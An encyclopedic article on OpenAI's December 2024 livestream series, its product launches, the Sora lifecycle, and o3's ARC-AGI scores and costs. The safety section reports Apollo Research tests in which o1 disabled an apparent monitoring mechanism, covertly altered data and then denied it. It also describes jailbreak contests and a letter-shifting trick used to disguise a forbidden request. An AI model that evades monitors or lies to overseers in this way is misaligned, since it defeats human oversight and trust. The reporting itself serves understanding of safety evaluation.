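# OpenAI's "12 Days of OpenAI" livestreams of December 2024 and the o3 benchmark claims

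## The twelve livestreams and what OpenAI announced

12 Days of OpenAI was a series of twelve short livestreams that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broadcast every weekday from 5 to 20 December 2024, each with a product launch or demonstration. On the first day, OpenAI launched the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, and a new $200-a-month subscription. It launched the video generator Sora on the third day and, on the last, previewed the model o3, which the public could not yet use. OpenAI also called the series "12 Days of Shipmas", for instance in its newsletter for educators, *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024).

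At the time, OpenAI offered ChatGPT for free, in a Plus plan at $20 a month, and in Team, Enterprise and Edu plans for organisations. Developers paid separately to build on its models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Most of this ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that answers immediately. In September 2024 the company had added o1-preview and o1-mini, early versions of a slower model.

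These were reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI (2024) describes training the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Through this training, o1 learned to write a long "chain of thought" before answering, in which it tries different strategies and corrects mistakes. Writing this uses computation every time someone asks a question. This is called test-time compute, as opposed to the computation used in training, and a company can sell more or less of it with the same model. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Test-time compute complicates these comparisons because a reasoning model's score can depend on how long the tester lets it work.

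Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the series on X on 4 December, the day before it began. His post, which appears in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces '12 days of OpenAI'* (2024), promised a launch or demo each weekday, "some big ones and some stocking stuffers". Commentators on social media correctly predicted Sora and the full o1. The first stream went out on YouTube at 10 a.m. Pacific time, according to VentureBeat (2024). The entries below draw on the day-by-day list on OpenAI's website and, for availability, on its launch posts and a TechRepublic roundup.

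| What OpenAI announced | New, or wider access to an existing product? | Could users have it that day? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (5 Dec): full o1; ChatGPT Pro | o1 left preview; Pro was new | Yes, on Plus, Team and Pro; Enterprise and Edu a week later |
| Day 2 (6 Dec): reinforcement fine-tuning | New | No, applications only |
| Day 3 (9 Dec): Sora | New product; model previewed in February | Plus and Pro, outside much of Europe; sign-ups soon paused |
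| Day 4 (10 Dec): Canvas | Wider; launched in October | Yes |
| Day 5 (11 Dec): ChatGPT in Apple Intelligence | Existing product inside Apple's software | Yes, on iPhone, iPad and Mac |
| Day 6 (12 Dec): video in Advanced Voice; a Santa voice | Wider | Video for subscribers from that week; Santa until the end of the month |
| Day 7 (13 Dec): Projects, folders for related chats | New feature | Plus, Pro and Team; Enterprise and Edu in January |
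| Day 8 (16 Dec): ChatGPT search | Wider; launched in October | Yes, now including free users with an account |
| Day 9 (17 Dec): o1 in the API; cheaper audio; other developer tools | Mostly wider | Yes, for developers, with some tools in beta |
| Day 10 (18 Dec): 1-800-CHATGPT, by phone and WhatsApp | New way to reach ChatGPT | Yes, free, as an experiment |
| Day 11 (19 Dec): links to more desktop apps | Wider | Yes, on the paid and Edu plans |
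| Day 12 (20 Dec): preview of o3 and o3-mini | New | No, applications from safety researchers only |

On half of the days, OpenAI mainly extended something it already had. On the second and twelfth days, it gave the general public a form to fill in but nothing to use. TechRepublic called the twelfth day's announcement the biggest news of the series.

### o1 and ChatGPT Pro

The full version of o1, released on the first day, accepted images as well as text, unlike o1-preview. In its announcement on X, OpenAI also described the model as faster and better at coding, mathematics and writing (reproduced in TestingCatalog, 2024). Part of the speed came from shorter chains of thought. In a further post, the company said o1 made 34% fewer "major errors on difficult real-world questions" than o1-preview (quoted in Kowatek, 2024). That figure came from OpenAI's own testing, and the post did not describe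 the questions.

ChatGPT Pro cost $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Pro plan with reasoning-optimized o1 pro mode LLM* (2024). Subscribers got unlimited use of o1, o1-mini, GPT-4o and Advanced Voice, the spoken version of ChatGPT. The main attraction was o1 pro mode, a version of o1 that uses more test-time compute on each question. Its answers took long enough that ChatGPT showed a progress bar and sent a notification when they were ready. OpenAI aimed the plan at researchers and engineers, and gave ten free subscriptions to medical researchers at American institutions.

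OpenAI's case for pro mode rested on reliability. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* compared the models on competition mathematics, competitive programming and graduate-level science questions, counting a question as solved only if a model got it right in all four of four attempts. This rule can greatly widen small differences. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and its attempts are independent, it passes about 66% of them (0.9⁴). A model at 98% passes about 92%, so a gap of 8 points grows to about 27. The gap widens less on real questions, because a model tends to get some right every time and others never. Still, consistency matters to someone who relies on a single answer, and the four-attempt score measures it more directly than an average does.

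OpenAI also cited outside expert testers, who found pro mode's answers more dependable in data science, programming and case law analysis. Neither kind of evidence settles whether the extra reliability was worth $180 a month more than Plus, which already included limited use of o1.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning and Canvas

On the second day, OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning for organisations with specialised tasks, such as reading case law or making diagnoses from medical guidelines. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, the customer supplies correct answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model learns instead from a grader, a program that scores its answers.

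OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the procedure. For each prompt in the customer's data, the system samples several answers and runs the grader on each. It then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely. Scores range from 0 to 1, and customers can choose to give partial credit.

One of the guide's examples is a questionnaire about a company's security policy. Half of the score depends on the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half on the explanation, which a second language model grades. If two answers have explanations worth 0.5 but only the first has the right verdict, the first scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the second scores 0.25. The textbook form of this kind of training, a policy-gradient update, changes the probability of each answer according to the difference between its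 score and the average for that prompt. The average here is 0.5, so the first answer becomes more likely and the second less likely.

The same arithmetic explains the limits OpenAI lists. If every sampled answer scores zero, the model has no differences to learn from, so it must already succeed at the task some of the time. Tasks with few possible answers are also a poor fit, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. And if qualified experts disagree about the right answer, no grader can encode it. Within those limits, the method needs little data, and the guide recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples.

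In December 2024 OpenAI opened only an alpha programme for selected universities, research institutions and companies, and planned a public release for early 2025, according to notes on the stream by Image to Notes. The Decoder reported that verified organisations later got access to the method in a version for the newer o4-mini model. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. Existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice that a customer posted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the developer forum.

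Day 4 was about canvas, a window beside the chat in which a user and ChatGPT edit the same document or piece of code. OpenAI had introduced it as a beta in October. In December it opened canvas to all GPT-4o users on the web and in the Windows app, and added support for Python and for custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. This was one of the smaller announcements, which Altman had called "stocking stuffers", and people could try it that afternoon.

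### Sora, from preview to shutdown

Sora had the longest history of anything in the series. OpenAI first showed the model in February 2024 with sample clips, but gave access only to red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to a number of artists, designers and filmmakers. Sora is a diffusion model, so it starts from a video that looks like static and removes the noise over many steps. It handles video as small patches of space and time, much as a language model handles text as fragments of words.

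In November, some members of the artists' programme leaked access to the tool. In an open letter quoted by Quartz, they complained of "art washing" and wrote that artists "are not your unpaid R&D". OpenAI halted the rollout, and about two weeks later the product was on sale.

On 9 December, OpenAI released Sora Turbo, a faster version of Sora, on a separate website. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), subscribers could make clips of up to 20 seconds at up to 1080p resolution, from text or from their own images and videos. Plus subscribers could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, or fewer at 720p, and Pro subscribers got ten times as much use. OpenAI excluded under-18s, users on organisational plans, and everyone in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It let only a small pilot group upload images of people, because of the danger of deepfakes. It acknowledged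 that the model often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions.

On the stream, Altman presented video as part of OpenAI's path to artificial general intelligence because a model learns from it "how we do things in the world", as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI stopped creating new Sora accounts on launch day because of heavy traffic, according to ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*. "We significantly underestimated demand", Altman wrote in a post quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI Launches Sora, Faces High Traffic and Sign Up Issues*. Sign-ups were still closed later that week, according to EMARKETER's *Launch of OpenAI’s Sora faces traffic struggles, delayed access*. Sora was therefore "available today" only to paying subscribers in supported countries who had created an account before sign-ups closed.

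OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) claimed better physics and introduced synchronised speech and sound effects. OpenAI built the launch around an invitation-only iPhone app with a social feed, available first in the United States and Canada. The app's main feature let people record themselves once and then appear in their own or their friends' generated videos. OpenAI had kept likenesses almost entirely out of the product ten months earlier, but it offered this feature to every invited user and let them withdraw consent at any time.

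On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora. A spokesperson told CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* that demand for compute was growing and that the research team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) likewise said Sora used a lot of computing power while the company was concentrating on business customers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on 26 April 2026, less than seventeen months after the December launch. The API closed on 24 September.

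### The safety documents

OpenAI published safety reports, which it calls system cards, with both o1 and Sora. In the o1 card, it rated the model a medium risk overall, the highest rating at which its rules then allowed release. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and for acting autonomously.

The results on misuse are mixed. On a hard set of forbidden requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, against 71% for GPT-4o. Red teamers who compared the two models without knowing which was which judged o1 safer in about 60% of conversations and GPT-4o safer in 28%. But in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to extract harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1 writing longer and more detailed answers once someone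 has got past its refusals, which the automatic grader then scores as more severe. That may well be right, but the extra detail also makes a harmful answer worse.

Two outside groups tested o1 before release. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, told the model to pursue a goal at all costs and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In these tests, o1 tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time and covertly altered data in its own favour in 19% of cases. When questioned afterwards, o1 nearly always denied this or gave a false explanation. Apollo designed the scenarios to provoke scheming, so the rates don't show how often o1 would behave this way in ordinary use. Without the instruction to pursue the goal at all costs, the figures fell to under 1% and 6%.

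METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested an earlier version of o1 on a set of long computer tasks. With a simple scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and prompts), o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the system choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR did not regard even this result as an upper limit on the model's abilities.

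OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that red teamers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 of Sora's generations between September and December. They found, for example, that a medical or science-fiction setting weakened the filters against sexual content, until OpenAI added further safeguards. A classifier meant to block realistic images of children caught 97.9% of them in a test on almost 5,000 images. It also wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 images of drawn or animated children, which OpenAI's policy allowed. The company accepted these errors in order to miss few real children.

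On the last day OpenAI explained the technique behind o1's refusals. Earlier methods use written safety rules only to label training examples, so a model has to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the text of the rules directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and collects answers whose chains of thought refer to those rules. A second model, which can also see the rules, filters out the poor ones.
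3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The model now has to recall the rules, because they are no longer in front of it.
4. It applies reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring the answers.

In the company's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payments by shifting each letter thirteen places, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the request, identifies the trick and goes through the policy on illegal activity. It then refuses.

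The method needs no human-written answers, so it is easy to extend. But it relies heavily on the second model, because an error in how that model applies the rules would affect both the selection of examples and the rewards. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. These were the company's own comparisons, and they are somewhat hard to reconcile with the Gray Swan contest. On one test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the finished o1 scored lower than o1-preview (94% against almost 98%), according to the o1 card.

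OpenAI closed the series by previewing o3, presenting its scores on the benchmarks ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, and inviting outside safety researchers to apply for early access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested building better tests for dangerous capabilities and developing controlled demonstrations of harm that existing models could not yet cause. The programme was to supplement the company's formal testing, which included work with the American and British AI safety institutes. According to VentureBeat, applicants described their research and chose between o3 and the smaller o3-mini. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), accepted applicants could use the models only for safety research, and the company could read their prompts and withdraw access without notice. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

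## How the format was received and whether it was repeated

Reactions to the series were mixed, and most of the surviving record is informal: live blogs, threads on OpenAI's developer forum, newsletters and a few news stories. These sources show what people noticed, enjoyed and complained about, but not whether the livestreams sold subscriptions. Even a jump in sales would not settle that question, because OpenAI introduced new products and a new way of presenting them in the same two weeks, and either could have caused it.

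The size of the audience is also uncertain. According to a summary in the forum thread *Let's watch it together* (2024), one member noticed more than 3,000 people waiting for the first stream. That number excludes people who joined late or watched the recording, and there are no reliable view counts for the individual days. Altman said that month that OpenAI had 300 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI is done with Shipmas and staring down daunting challenges for 2025* (2024), a CNBC story published by NBC Los Angeles. Most of those users probably learned about the launches from the press or from ChatGPT itself, if at all.

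### Short streams and daily guesses

The technology site TechRadar liked the streams' brevity. In its live blog, *12 Days of OpenAI* (2024), a writer recalled fearing hours of exposition when Altman sat down with three engineers on the first day. The stream turned out to be short, and the writer expected the rest of the news to be "digestible" in daily portions. In *Live blog*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) followed the last stream, which by his timestamps lasted about 22 minutes and included the results for o3, a demonstration of o3-mini and an explanation of deliberative alignment.

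OpenAI often let the people who had built a product present it. On the last day Hongyu Ren, a researcher who had trained o3-mini, took part in an unusually technical demonstration. The presenters had o3-mini write a small program with a text box, which sent whatever they typed to the model and ran the code that came back. They then used the program to ask o3-mini for a script that would test it on graduate-level science questions. Willison noticed that the presenters were copying code by hand into a terminal, and suggested that OpenAI needed its own version of MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to other software. The presenters also showed that o3-mini reached 89.8% at best on an internal test of producing answers in a fixed format, behind the older GPT-4o at 95.5%.

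The daily schedule led viewers to guess what would come next, and OpenAI encouraged this with an advent calendar on its website. Before the second stream, TechRadar wished for free access to ChatGPT search and imagined a video call with Santa Claus. OpenAI launched live video and a voice-only Santa on the sixth day, and made ChatGPT search free on the eighth. At least a few people followed the series from one day to the next. In the forum thread *Day 6 of Shipmas* (2024), one user had spotted the name of a researcher in vision, language and sound on that day's YouTube page and correctly guessed what was coming. Another post joked about the coffee cups on the presenters' table, which had been props until someone used them to demonstrate the video feature.

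NBC Los Angeles described the series as a "marketing blitz" that shifted attention from the drama around OpenAI to its technology. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a rival, was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit corporation, and several senior people had left. In a survey of 600 corporate technology buyers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen from 50% to 34% in a year. OpenAI had also just hired its first chief marketing officer. These facts suggest that publicity was one purpose of the series, but OpenAI did not comment for the NBC story.

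### Minor features and a finale nobody could use

Expectations partly caused the disappointment that followed. The day before the series began, The Decoder's *OpenAI launches "12 Days of OpenAI"* named the full o1 and Sora as likely releases and reported that OpenAI had ruled out a successor to GPT-4 that year. OpenAI released both products within three days, which left nine streams with few announcements that people were already waiting for.

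By the sixth day, forum users were talking about filler. One wrote that an OpenAI employee, whose name the user had forgotten, had called that day's announcement filler. This is hearsay, and the same thread contains delighted reactions to the video feature. The mood was worse in *Day 11 of Shipmas*, where a user wrote "I need to learn to deal with disappointment". OpenAI had launched a telephone number for ChatGPT the day before, and other users joked that it would next accept letters by post or complained that it lacked fax support.

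James Hills, who helps OpenAI's large customers use its technology, gave the company's answer to such jokes in OpenAI's *Technical Success Office Hours (December 2024)* (2025), an online session held after the eleventh stream. He acknowledged that some announcements were smaller than others, but called the telephone number an important step towards giving as many people as possible free access to the models. That is a fair point, because people who complain on a developer forum are the least likely to need a telephone line. Hills gave only a quick overview of five of the eleven days, including the telephone day, and spent the session on the other six. This choice suited a technical audience and was not a ranking, since he also called the video feature "pretty magical".

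A similar defence applies to the days on which OpenAI relaunched canvas and search. Opening search to everyone with a free account probably changed more people's use of ChatGPT than o1 pro mode did, but the event itself had little substance. With a stream every weekday, the company had to present something whether or not anything important was ready.

Developers had a more specific complaint. On the first day, a forum user objected that the excitement was displacing developers' concerns and wanted to see features in the API instead. OpenAI added the finished o1 to the API on the ninth day, at $15 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $60 per million output tokens. At first only customers in "usage tier 5", OpenAI's highest, had access, according to the newsletter *Google adds Thinking Mode to Flash 2.0*. Those developers had waited twelve days for the model, and others had to wait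 longer. Hills's colleague Kevin Alwell called the ninth day "a little bit of a mini dev day", a reference to the company's developer conference.

The new $200 subscription also drew criticism. TechRadar thought the $20 plan would suit almost everybody and suspected that the $200 plan was there to make $20 look cheap. A user on the forum found the gap between the two prices hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity.

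The last stream divided people for a different reason. Five minutes before it started, Willison saw from the title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", that he would probably not get a new model to try, and called this "a little disappointing". InfoQ's *Recap of OpenAI Highlights Key Updates in 12-Day "Shipmas"* (2024) quoted a post in which Pratik Desai, an author, described the launches as "epic" and predicted a crazy 2025. The preview gave people who follow the field early news of the results. But because o3 was only previewed, almost nobody outside OpenAI could check the scores, which later became more important than any complaint about filler.

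On the day the series ended, NBC Los Angeles reported that some people celebrated a strong finish to the year while others saw far more hype than substance. The story gave no figures for how many people held each view, and the forum threads can't show this either because their posters are unusually keen users of OpenAI's products.

### Google's launches in the same fortnight

Google announced competing AI products during the same two weeks. On 11 December, the day of the Apple stream, it unveiled its Gemini 2.0 model and prototypes of two agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The next morning, a user wrote on OpenAI's forum that "Google stole the show yesterday". On 16 December, Google DeepMind announced the video generator Veo 2. Later that week, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that displayed its chain of thought, which OpenAI's models did not.

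Several writers described these launches as a reply to OpenAI. Louie's newsletter *TAI 130* made the claim in its headline. *The next big thing* (2024), an article apparently from The Economist, used the phrase "not to be outdone" and described the name "shipmas" as grating. Loukides (2025), in *Radar Trends to Watch*, wrote that Google had "responded with a flurry of announcements". But he then used "not to be outdone" for nearly everything, including an operating system for headsets and a privacy tool from Anthropic, and even wrote that OpenAI previewed o3 so as not to be outdone by Google. The phrase reads as a running joke and is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Google could have moved an announcement by a few days to compete for attention, but it could hardly have developed Gemini 2.0 in the week after Altman announced the series.

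Observers also disagreed about which company had come out ahead. Lukas Haas, quoted by InfoQ, credited OpenAI with great products but few new models, and Google with the reverse. *The next big thing* instead stressed that both companies were putting products before models, but it appeared on 16 December, before Flash Thinking and o3 were announced.

Whether Sora or Veo 2 seemed better depended largely on whether one compared announcements or usable products. Meyer's *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora* (Fortune, 2024) reported that Veo 2 could produce video at up to 4K resolution. But ETCentric's *Veo 2 Is Unveiled Weeks After Google Debuted Veo in Preview* (2024) noted that people could use it only through an experimental service with a waiting list, which capped clips at eight seconds and 720p. Subscribers who had managed to create a Sora account could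 already make longer and sharper clips at its top settings, though the reviewer Marques Brownlee found that Sora almost always went wrong with animals walking on four legs. People annoyed that OpenAI had previewed o3 without releasing it had similar reason to be annoyed about Veo 2.

Other companies also released AI products in December 2024. Incera and Johnston (2025), analysts at S&P Global Market Intelligence, listed OpenAI's "campaign" alongside releases from Amazon, Meta and others. Loukides thought the month's most important announcement might be DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that performed about as well as the leading ones and cost roughly a tenth as much to train. Ethan Mollick (2024), in *What just happened*, published the day before the o3 preview, called some of the month's new products revolutionary and others incremental, and said that anyone would struggle to keep up. With so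 many releases, a daily stream helped OpenAI stay in the news, but it also gave people less time to absorb each announcement before the next.

### The outage on 11 December

About five hours after the fifth stream began, all of OpenAI's services started to fail. ChatGPT, Sora and the API were badly degraded or unavailable for much of the time between 3:16 and 7:38 p.m. Pacific, according to the company's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

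The cause was a new monitoring tool. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of servers managed by software called Kubernetes. A control plane coordinates each cluster. The tool made every server send demanding requests to the control plane, and in the largest clusters, with thousands of servers, the requests overwhelmed it. Programs could then no longer look up one another's addresses. Servers kept copies of those addresses for about 20 minutes, which hid the damage while engineers continued to install the tool elsewhere. The engineers soon identified the cause but could not remove the tool, because they needed the control plane to do it.

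The outage's timing invited suspicion. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and Sora were down* noted that it came in the middle of the series, days after Sora's release and on the day Apple rolled out its ChatGPT integration. OpenAI said that no recent launch had caused it. This is the company's own account, but it is detailed and fairly embarrassing, and the faulty tool could have done the same damage in any week. A critic could still ask why OpenAI was changing its infrastructure during such a busy fortnight. The pause in Sora sign-ups was more clearly connected to the series, since Altman blamed it on demand. Another large outage, on 26 December, came after the series had ended. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* attributed it to a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre.

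### No sign of a second series in 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have held another series in December 2025, although Digital Trends' *Here's everything OpenAI announced in the past 12 days* had called the 2024 one "inaugural". When a forum user asked about a repeat in *12 Days of Shipmas again this year*, the first reply was "Doubtful". Another user reported that OpenAI employees had answered the same question on X with "Please, don't!", and guessed that so many launches at Christmas had been hard on the team. That explanation is plausible but second-hand. One user asked instead for twelve days without service failures.

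OpenAI did release new features in December 2025, but it announced them separately. On 1 December, OpenAI (2025) announced three holiday tools in ChatGPT, made with NORAD, which "tracks" Santa's journey each year. On 16 December, it launched a new image generator with a written post, titled *ChatGPT slike so tu* (2025) in the Slovenian version.

OpenAI kept using livestreams, but much less often. As of October 2026, its page of past livestreams listed none between 28 October 2025 and 21 April 2026. The ten most recent entries covered thirteen months, while the 2024 series had twelve streams in sixteen days. Most of the ten were about a single product, such as GPT-5 or the Atlas browser. The closest to a series was a pair of streams on 8 and 9 July 2026, the first about a new version of ChatGPT's voice feature and the second about ChatGPT Work.

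## The o3 scores on ARC-AGI, measured with an outside group

Four people presented the last stream, on 20 December 2024. Video Highlight's *OpenAI o3 and o3-mini* lists them as Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Hongyu Ren and a guest, Greg Kamradt. Chen was OpenAI's senior vice-president of research. Kamradt was president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks and offers prize money for programs that solve them. Altman said OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that". o3-mini came out on 31 January 2025 and o3 on 16 April.

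Much of the stream consisted of charts, which Willison described in his live blog. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, o3 scored 96.7% and o1 83.3%, a difference of about four of the 30 questions on that year's two papers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 scored 87.7% and o1 78.0%. Codeforces, a site for programming contests, gives contestants Elo ratings like those of chess players. There o3 reached 2727, o3-mini at its highest setting 2073, and o1 1891. Under the standard Elo formula, a contestant who leads by d points should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 99% for o3's 836-point lead over o1.

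These figures and the FrontierMath score were OpenAI's own, but the company invited ARC-AGI's owner to announce the result on that benchmark. According to a machine transcript on Coconote, Kamradt told viewers that ARC-AGI had gone unbeaten for five years and that beating it would be an important milestone towards general intelligence. His chart showed o1 scoring between 25% and 32%, depending on how much computation it used, and o3 scoring 75.7% and 87.5%.

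According to Willison, Kamradt also said that no model had beaten the top human result before. If that is what he meant, he was probably too generous to o3. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), cites an earlier estimate that people score about 85% on average, based on part of the easier training set. By that estimate, o3's best score was roughly that of an average person, and the best people presumably score higher.

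### What an ARC-AGI-1 task looks like

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the benchmark in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill, as opposed to how much it already knows. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then applies the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a very small example, in which each number stands for a colour and a slash separates the rows:

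| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with the one colour that isn't 0, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. None of the example inputs contains the colour 8 or has its coloured square in the bottom right corner, so memorising colours and positions doesn't help. The solver gets two attempts. An answer must match exactly, so getting three of the four squares right scores nothing. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and much less obvious rules.

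Chollet made 1,000 tasks by hand. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* divides them into 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private ones. The foundation uses the private tasks in its competition, where programs run without an internet connection. This rules out models such as o3, which run on their developers' servers, so the foundation tests them on the semi-private tasks instead. Those tasks are unpublished, but the foundation has to send them to the developer's servers for each test. It had already sent them to OpenAI to test o1, so their secrecy depended partly on OpenAI not keeping them.

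### The December test

Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports the results for o3-preview. The foundation tested the model on the semi-private and public evaluation tasks, at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Cost as listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
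| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

A sample is one attempt at the task. Mitchell understood the procedure as a vote in which the model answers the same prompt many times independently and the system returns the most common answer. If the model has a 40% chance of finding the right answer on each attempt and its wrong answers all differ, the right answer will appear at least twice in six attempts, and so win the vote, about 77% of the time. In 1,024 attempts, it is practically certain to win. But if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it finds the right answer, extra attempts make that mistake more likely to win. This would explain why about 172 times as much compute raised the semi-private score by only 12 points.

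On the semi-private tasks, both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the expensive run gave the model more attempts, not longer to think on each one. On the public tasks, however, the larger run used only about half as many tokens per attempt as the smaller one, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks, and gave no further details. This was legitimate, because the training set exists for this purpose, and the best programs in the 2024 competition had also trained on it, often with many artificial variations. But ARC Prize reported that it had not tested a version without this training, so nobody could tell how much of the jump from o1's 32% came from a better general model and how much from practice on this kind of puzzle. Mitchell thought the training conflicted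 with Chollet's original idea that a solver should need little or no training in the domain.

She also thought that 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions. If they were a random sample of similar puzzles, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way for the 75.7% score and 6.5 for the 87.5% score. That is far too small to explain the gap between o1 and o3, but large enough to make it unclear whether o3 would reliably beat the foundation's 85% target. The model's higher scores on the public tasks might suggest that it had seen some of them online, but they might also be due to chance or easier puzzles, since the foundation didn't match the difficulty of its sets until ARC-AGI-2, the successor benchmark.

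The testing was partly independent of OpenAI. The foundation owned the puzzles and checked the answers, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my* quotes Kamradt as saying "we verified the o3 results". But OpenAI supplied the model and decided how much computation it would use. Kamradt also announced on stage that the two organisations would develop future benchmarks together, so the foundation had some interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. It still published the training caveat and the costs, and released the model's attempts on the public tasks for others to examine.

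### What a score of 87.5% cost

ARC Prize estimated the costs in its table by multiplying the number of tokens by a retail price. o3-preview never had a retail price, so the foundation borrowed the prices of other OpenAI models. It currently uses the price of o3-pro, a later model, which is $80 per million tokens. At that price, the 1,024-sample run on the 100 semi-private tasks, which used 5.7 billion tokens, would cost $456,000, or $4,560 per task.

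That figure has changed considerably. In December 2024, ARC Prize put the six-sample run on the public tasks at $6,677, according to Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. This works out at $60 per million tokens, the price of o1's output. In March 2025, the foundation switched to the much higher price of o1-pro, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro. One row of the table seems to have missed the last change. At $80 per million, 111 million tokens cost $8,880, but the table lists $66,772, which implies a price of about $600. Applying each price to the semi-private runs gives very different costs for exactly the same work:

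| Price used by ARC Prize | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro) | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The top score was uneconomic at any of these prices. Chollet's team had paid people about $5 per task, so at the current estimate o3-preview cost roughly five times as much as a person in the cheaper setting and 900 times as much in the expensive one. None of these figures shows what OpenAI actually spent on hardware and electricity.

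ARC Prize accepted the 75.7% score for its public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit, and excluded the 87.5% score. The limit applied to the retail cost of a whole run, not to each puzzle, so whether a model qualified depended partly on what its developer charged. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* use the same wording, listing only systems that "required less than $10,000 to run". ARC Prize's report on o3 does not specify whether the public tasks counted towards the total. In December 2024 this made no difference, because the two six-sample runs together cost about $8,700. At o3-pro's price they would have cost about $11,600, and at o1-pro's price the semi-private run alone would have exceeded the limit.

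### Chollet's reading and the objections to it

Chollet regarded the result as a breakthrough. GPT-3 had scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, even though models had become far larger. He described an ordinary language model as a store of small programs learned from human text. It responds to a prompt by fetching and running a suitable program, so it does badly when it has none for the task. He thought o3 could combine what it knew into a new program while working on a problem.

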